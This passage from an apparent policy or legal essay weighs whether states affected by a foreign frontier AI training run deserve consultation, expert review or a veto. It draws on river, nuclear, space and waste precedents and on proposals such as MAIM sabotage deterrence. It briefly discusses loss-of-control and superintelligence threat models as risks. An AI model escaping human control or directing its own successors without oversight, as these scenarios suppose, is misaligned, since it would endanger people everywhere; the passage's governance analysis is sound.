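The remedy would depend on how quickly B found out. In Pulp Mills, the Court saw no reason to order Uruguay to stop its procedural breaches, because they had already ended. If B learned of the training from a newspaper on 10 May and obtained an urgent order as quickly as Malaysia did, the order would come in August. A four-month pre-training run would be over by then, but the arbitrators could still halt the reinforcement learning and the release. They could also order A to guarantee that it would follow the procedure next time. The Court orders such guarantees only in special circumstances,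 and a secret licence should count as one.

### Objections to consulting on AI

AI progress may be too fast for this kind of consultation. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months preparing Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time the institute used it. The Jakarta Post reports that this took just over five hours, while Help Net Security reports a median of 15.4 hours. The institute sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow. A forecast that A sends in January could therefore be badly out of date by May.

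This is a good reason not to build a consultation around a forecast. But most of what B obtains, including the checkpoints and the incident line, does not depend on the forecast being right. B's imitation hospital is more vulnerable to rapid progress, because a test that every new model passes can no longer show which models are more dangerous. B would have to keep making the test harder.

Companies and security agencies will worry more about secrets. A can protect most of its own by letting B's evaluators use the model without copying it. B's secrets are harder to protect, because an accurate copy of its power grid would help an attacker plan, and A might one day be that attacker. B should therefore test the model on an invented network that uses the same software as its hospitals but a different layout. The institute did something similar when it built Zero Energy around a fictional company.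 The results would be less precise, but B would not have to reveal where its real systems are weak. Some risk remains on both sides, and Triolo thinks the durability of the American and Chinese channel will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

Many states would want to be consulted, and if 40 of them each asked for ten days with the model at every checkpoint, the company could hardly finish training it. A could invite joint evaluation teams instead. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies similar to the UK institute, and one of these could test for several governments at once. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) favour a system in which evaluators and regulators give each other safety assurances across borders. B would have to trust a foreign laboratory, which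 is reasonable for common office software but less so for B's own grid. A could reserve individual access for countries with systems that nobody else can test.

A rival might also use the talks to slow A down, or to raise other issues. The Los Angeles Times reports that when American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Each side could therefore suspect the other of using safety talks to gain an advantage.

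A's best protection is that its rival has no veto. The rival can use up the 60 days, but it cannot extend them by refusing to agree, and A can decline to discuss export controls in a consultation about hospital software. The delay still harms A if it is in a close race, especially when the company is ready to start before the talks end. Talks can be useful even between states that distrust each other. A few months after the meeting in Switzerland, the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

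Finally, B may have no court to go to. Without the arbitration clause, A's legal risk falls to zero and refusal costs it $15 million. A would still give the 30 days' warning, but it would refuse the evaluators unless B paid more than $5 million towards them. The result is almost the same with arbitrators who can only declare a breach, because a declaration adds only half a million dollars to the cost of refusal. B should therefore care less about whether a tribunal has jurisdiction than about whether it can stop A in time.

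A government with no court to turn to can also use its own law. Caputo and colleagues suggested that a British statute could cover foreign companies whose systems might have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom, for cases where assurances from foreign regulators were not enough. B could pass a similar law and fine the company or exclude it from public contracts. This would work only if the company wanted B's business, and a small country might need the model more than the company needed its customers.

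## Whether extreme risk could justify a consent requirement

In the invented case, B obtained evaluators, a month's warning and a promise of compensation, but it could not stop the training run. That may be a fair bargain if the worst outcome is a few weeks of hospital outages, but it is much harder to defend if the run could kill everyone in B.

The argument for a veto starts from the idea that denying other states a veto is tolerable only if the host can repair or pay for the harm it causes. People fear some harms from AI that no host could repair or pay for. On this argument, a state facing such harm should not have to accept another state's decision to risk it.

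### Harm that nobody can repair

In the leading cases, someone could have remedied any harm afterwards. Engineers at Lake Lanoux could open a valve, and a court could have ordered Uruguay to close its mill. No court order would help much after an engineered pandemic, and extinction would leave nobody to bring a claim or pay compensation.

But international law does not require that possible harm be repairable before a state goes ahead. A dam failure can kill the residents of a town downstream, which no compensation can undo, yet the upstream state does not need the downstream state's consent to build the dam. The International Law Commission's articles give affected states no veto, even over ultrahazardous activities. The 2025 climate opinion does not require consent either, although it concerned a threat to the survival of some island states.

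The claim about repair is therefore stronger as a moral argument than as a reading of the law. People more readily accept a decision they dislike if someone can reverse it later, and a state that loses a dispute over a mill survives and can bring another case.

### How likely such harm is

Scientists disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, as Druzin and colleagues concede, and so do governments. GCSP finds that governments are converging on four extreme dangers, and almost none disputes that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons. The danger they debate most, and find hardest to define, is a system that its operators cannot control. This is a problem for the veto argument, because many of its examples of irreparable harm rely on loss of control.

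The missing probability matters a great deal. If a training run has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8,000 worldwide, or ten in a country of ten million. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected number is 80 million, and almost any delay would be worth it. Nobody can yet say which probability is closer to the truth for a particular run. The calculation also leaves out the generations who would never be born, which is one reason some philosophers take even tiny chances of extinction seriously.

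Nuclear regulators can be more precise about risk. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites an American goal of fewer than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. It also quotes the UK AI Security Institute's warning that its evaluations cannot certify an AI system as safe. With the risk this uncertain, government B cannot show that the run is dangerous, and government A cannot show that it is safe.

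Some analysts doubt that one training run could be so decisive. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, expects superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, to emerge unevenly and in many small steps. He sees the main danger as a growing series of separate attacks and accidents, which societies can prepare for. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think instead that a country whose AI systems did all its AI research could leap far ahead of its rivals, or lose control, within months or years. Very few runs would justify a veto if Mazarr is right, though a handful might if Hendrycks and Khoja are.

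A veto, like a standstill, would also achieve little if a third country soon trained a similar model.

### Whose decision it is

The strongest argument for requiring consent is fairness. A's companies would earn most of the profits, and A's government might accept a 1 percent chance of disaster to stay ahead of a rival, while B would run much the same risk for little gain. A does have a reason to be careful that a country sending its smoke abroad lacks, because a global catastrophe would kill A's own citizens too. But a government racing a rival can easily persuade itself that the risk is small.

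However, if B can stop the run, everyone else has to live with B's decision. If the model would have helped to find a cancer drug, patients in other countries would lose time that they cannot get back. B is also only one of the 192 other members of the United Nations, all of which could claim a veto over a risk to all humanity. Suppose each has just a 1 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is

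1 − 0.99<sup>192</sup> ≈ 0.85

or 85 percent. Real governments influence one another, so the true figure would differ, but even a very tolerant world would block most runs.

A veto for B alone would not solve the problem either, because A could buy B's agreement and leave the other 191 states exposed. Fairness therefore suggests that, at least for the most dangerous runs, states should decide together instead of leaving the decision to the host or to any single affected state.

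### Reactors, satellites and waste

The Lac Lanoux award left open the possibility of a special rule for abnormal risks. How states have handled other dangerous activities shows whether they have since wanted such a rule.

Belarus built a nuclear power plant at Ostrovets, about 40 kilometres from the region around Lithuania's capital, Vilnius. The Espoo Convention of 1991 requires its members to assess such a project's effects abroad, consult the countries at risk and take due account of the results, but it does not require those countries' consent. Lithuania took part in the assessment from 2008. According to *Espoo committee*, from the Lithuanian news site 15min, Lithuania filed a complaint in June 2011, and its environment minister said Belarus had left questions about nuclear safety unanswered.

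The convention's members agreed with Lithuania, but this did not stop the plant. In June 2014 they found that Belarus had breached the convention when it began construction, and asked it to seek an independent assessment from the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Mitev (2014) reports in *Belarus Nuclear Plant In Non-Compliance With Espoo Convention*. In February 2019 they decided that Belarus had also broken the convention in choosing the site, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The construction site of the Ostrovets NPP chosen in violation*. The first reactor joined the grid in November 2020 and the second in May 2023, according to *Литва потребовала в Совете ЕС по окружающей среде приостановить работу БелАЭС*, by the Russian news agency Interfax. Lithuania was still protesting in March 2026, this time about plans for a third reactor, in a note the Council of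 the European Union published as *Environmental and safety implications of the Belarusian Nuclear Power Plant in Ostrovets* (2026).

With a veto, Lithuania could have stopped the plant in 2011. It is hard to say whether that would have been a good result. Belarus considered the complaint political and, according to *Belarus urges to prevent political manipulation of Espoo Convention instruments* from its state news agency BelTA, wanted the other members to prevent political manipulation of the convention. The reactors' record so far cannot settle the question, because even a reactor ten times more dangerous than the American goal allows would have a 99 percent chance of running for ten years without core damage.

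The Ostrovets case is strong evidence that irreparable harm does not already create a right of consent. A severe reactor accident can empty towns for decades, and treaties on nuclear accidents generally let states cap what the operator must pay. The parties to the Espoo Convention knew this and still chose consultation. A defender of the veto can fairly answer that a reactor accident does not threaten every country at once.

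Space law covers some dangers to the whole planet. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires a state to consult before an activity or experiment if it has reason to believe it could cause harmful interference with other countries' peaceful activities in space. Other parties may request consultation, but they cannot forbid the experiment. The launching state judges for itself whether it has reason to expect interference, which makes the duty easy to avoid. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile without consulting anyone first, leaving thousands of fragments in orbit. Article IX also requires states to avoid harming the Earth's environment with material they bring back from space, a remote but potentially irreversible danger, but it gives other states no veto over the mission.

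The Basel Convention requires a state's consent before anyone deliberately ships hazardous waste into or through it. A government exercises a similar power over its own territory when it refuses a foreign AI model access to its hospitals. Lithuania, however, had no veto over the Ostrovets nuclear plant, even though fallout from an accident there could enter its territory. This weakens the argument that a state should have a veto over AI training because a cyberattack, like waste, would enter its territory. The Basel rule seems to differ from the Ostrovets case because a waste shipment has a known destination, whereas an accident only might reach a particular country.

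When governments have found a danger unacceptable everywhere, they have tended to ban the activity for everyone. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because fallout was spreading around the world. They did this instead of giving countries downwind a veto over each test. The ban was weakened because France and China stayed outside it and kept testing. But it suggests that an AI treaty is more likely to prohibit certain training runs than to let each state approve or refuse them.

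### Between consultation and a veto

States could limit a host's freedom without giving any one neighbour a free hand. The table sets out five ways to do so.

| Mechanism | Who could block | What they could block | Protection against arbitrary refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standstill until a third party rules | The affected state for a time, then the tribunal | The start of a run | Judges examine the reasons, though only after a delay |
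| Binding expert review | A panel of experts | A run that the panel finds too dangerous | Neither government decides |
| Shifted burden of proof | Whoever judges the host's evidence | A run that the host cannot show to be safe enough | Good only if the standard is clear |
| Refusal by a qualified majority | For example, two-thirds of the treaty's members | A particular run | One state cannot refuse alone |
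| Agreed red lines | Nobody case by case, because the treaty itself forbids the run | Any run that crosses a line | The host accepted the line in advance |

Judge Skotnikov's reading of the River Uruguay treaty would have imposed a standstill, barring the host from going ahead until the court ruled. An AI treaty with a standstill could require the affected state to show a plausible danger within two weeks and the tribunal to rule within 90 days, to stop a rival from filing a weak claim just to gain time. The treaty would also have to say whether the training run may start if the tribunal misses its deadline. Allowing it to start would give the host a reason to delay the tribunal by withholding documents, while keeping it on hold would give the objector a reason to cause delay by sending too many.

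Malaysia and Singapore accepted the recommendations of their joint experts voluntarily. Binding expert review would let the experts stop a project, which governments may be reluctant to accept. The campaign group Bankwatch reports that in 2014 the Espoo Convention's committee found Ukraine in breach for extending the life of two old reactors at Rivne without considering the effects on its neighbours. The member states refused to endorse the finding. An AI panel's decisions should therefore take effect without a political vote. Governments should still decide how much risk is too much and write that numerical limit into the treaty, because experts can estimate a danger but have no special authority to decide who should bear it.

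Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, want to place the burden of proof on developers, who would have to supply positive evidence of safety, as other high-risk industries do. They accept that nobody can yet provide the ideal evidence, such as an explanation of how a model reaches its conclusions. Applied strictly, this burden would turn every objection into a ban. Luca Righetti expects that regulators will have to prove danger instead, and proposes tests that would convince almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. He points out that a model that can't answer biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous. A sensible compromise would let the affected state raise a specific danger with some evidence, and then require the host to show that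 its safeguards keep the risk below an agreed level.

A treaty could require a qualified majority to refuse a training run. If it had 40 members and the threshold were two-thirds, a government that only wanted to protect its own software industry would have to persuade 26 others. A bloc could still use its votes to bargain for something else, such as cheap access to the model. Some proposals avoid votes on foreign projects by moving the most dangerous work into a joint international laboratory. That fits the Lac Lanoux award well, because the tribunal accepted that consent is normal where states govern something together.

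Governments could agree by treaty on red lines, such as a ban on letting AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. A host country that signed the treaty would have limited its own sovereignty, and no foreign government would be refusing it permission. The lines would be hard to draw. Limits on computation are easy to check, but the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set thresholds for regulation anywhere from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. One of them would prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a quarter of the level that South Korean rules use as a reference point for closer scrutiny. Limits on dangerous abilities make more sense, but nobody can test for those abilities until training is under way, so such limits would work better as grounds for pausing a run than for refusing it.

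Red lines, with an expert panel to decide quickly whether a training run has crossed one, would answer the Lac Lanoux objection best. But they would not cover a danger that nobody thought to include. The panel could be allowed to respond to such a danger by ordering a short pause that would expire unless the members agreed on a new red line.

### Proposals for AI

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), published by the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, proposes binding rules for a narrow set of extreme risks. The rules would cover loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. They would apply only to systems that are trained with roughly 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations and are far more capable than earlier ones. A UN scientific panel would review the threshold. States would cooperate voluntarily on technical standards and keep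 full discretion over everything else.

Stauffacher argues that no country loses much by agreeing to avoid outcomes that would endanger every country. That is true of the outcomes, but governments disagree about which training runs risk causing them. His proposal also defines the systems it covers more fully than it defines who could stop one. He models it on the standards set for the world's largest banks after the 2008 financial crisis. National authorities apply those standards, and the international bodies that wrote them cannot legally bind anyone, so the precedent supports common rules more than it supports a requirement for foreign consent.

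His point about access is stronger. Most countries cannot build frontier models, and he expects them to reject any treaty that seems to stop them from catching up with those that can. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accepted restrictions in return for a promise of shared peaceful technology, and many poorer countries think the nuclear states never properly kept that promise. Such governments may value access to models and computing power more than the right to refuse a training run in California.

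Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty that comes closer to a veto. National AI safety institutes would test models above a computing threshold at intervals during development, and if they found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and would make no exception for an international laboratory. B would have no veto, but its institute might take part in the decision.

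For security reasons, however, an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. A's institute would then run the most important tests, and B would have to trust it. Many states have no such institute, though some researchers suggest creating regional ones.

Critics doubt that governments would sign any such treaty soon, because the United States and China are rivals and negotiations take time, and they prefer voluntary standards. American policy supports their doubts. According to GCSP, the executive order of June 2026 on testing models before release explicitly rejects mandatory licensing. The United States is therefore unlikely to let its companies depend on a foreign licence. Scholefield and colleagues admit that a treaty may require people to see the risk differently, which might happen only after AI has done serious harm.

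A moratorium would go further than either proposal. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Under such a ban no affected state would need a veto, because the activity would be unlawful everywhere. But somebody would have to decide when scientists had reached consensus, and a determined minority of them could keep the ban in place for a long time. The ban would also need a clear threshold for superintelligence, and there may be no obvious one if Mazarr is right that it will arrive in many small steps. An open letter in March 2023 asked for a pause of only six months, and Druzin and colleagues note that no pause followed.

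### Sabotage as an informal veto

A state without a lawful veto may try to stop a dangerous training run in other ways. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, argued that a government would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival achieve dominance through superintelligence. They call this standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. A government might first interfere covertly with a training run, then launch cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. They argue that fear of this response should discourage everyone from racing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may arise by default, and cites the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent.

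A consent requirement might seem safer, because a government that can refuse a training run has less reason to attack it. But a rule adopted for this reason would reward threats, and would benefit states with strong cyber forces more than B, which could not sabotage anyone. The right to refuse would also do little for a government that expected its rival to train the model in secret anyway.

A consent requirement could give a state a legal excuse for sabotage. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence only against an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", but neither the Charter nor the Lac Lanoux award gives that view much support. Sabotage short of force would normally need to be justified as a countermeasure, which a state may take only against a state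 that has already broken an obligation. If the law required B's consent, A would break an obligation by starting training without it, and B could then have grounds for a countermeasure.

Sabotage has all the faults that the tribunal saw in a veto when it is used to decide which training runs go ahead. The saboteur need not give reasons. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence can work even if nobody knows who carried out the attack, but a host would struggle to answer an objection from a government it cannot identify.

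Critics also doubt that the threat would work. Mazarr thinks that neither the United States nor China could destroy the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and prepare to attack, although China only wants to offer a national cloud service. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better defences could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks useless, which would leave only missiles.

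Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. They say that frightened governments would spy on each other and consider attacks anyway, and that their proposal adds agreed steps of escalation, regular talks and verification. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines, since vague American threats seem to have protected the power grid from a devastating cyberattack. They are right that a doctrine does not create the fear, but a public promise to attack on uncertain evidence could easily make it worse.

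Governments may be more willing to attack data centres than the critics assume. Stauffacher reports that attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf during fighting in June 2026, on the grounds that they supported one side's military operations. The outages disrupted banks, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. These strikes took place in an existing conflict, so they don't show that anyone would start a war over a training run. But an attack meant to prevent harm from AI could do similar harm to bystanders.

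Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and also proposes heavy spending to protect society from damage that AI might do. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, likewise proposes making the American AI industry harder to disrupt. Both approaches would leave other countries without a say over American training runs, but notice and consultation could at least prevent some false alarms. If China had told the United States what its chips were for, and let outsiders check, the imagined attack would have lost its justification. A government convinced that its rival was lying would not be much reassured by the notice, and might not believe the inspectors either.
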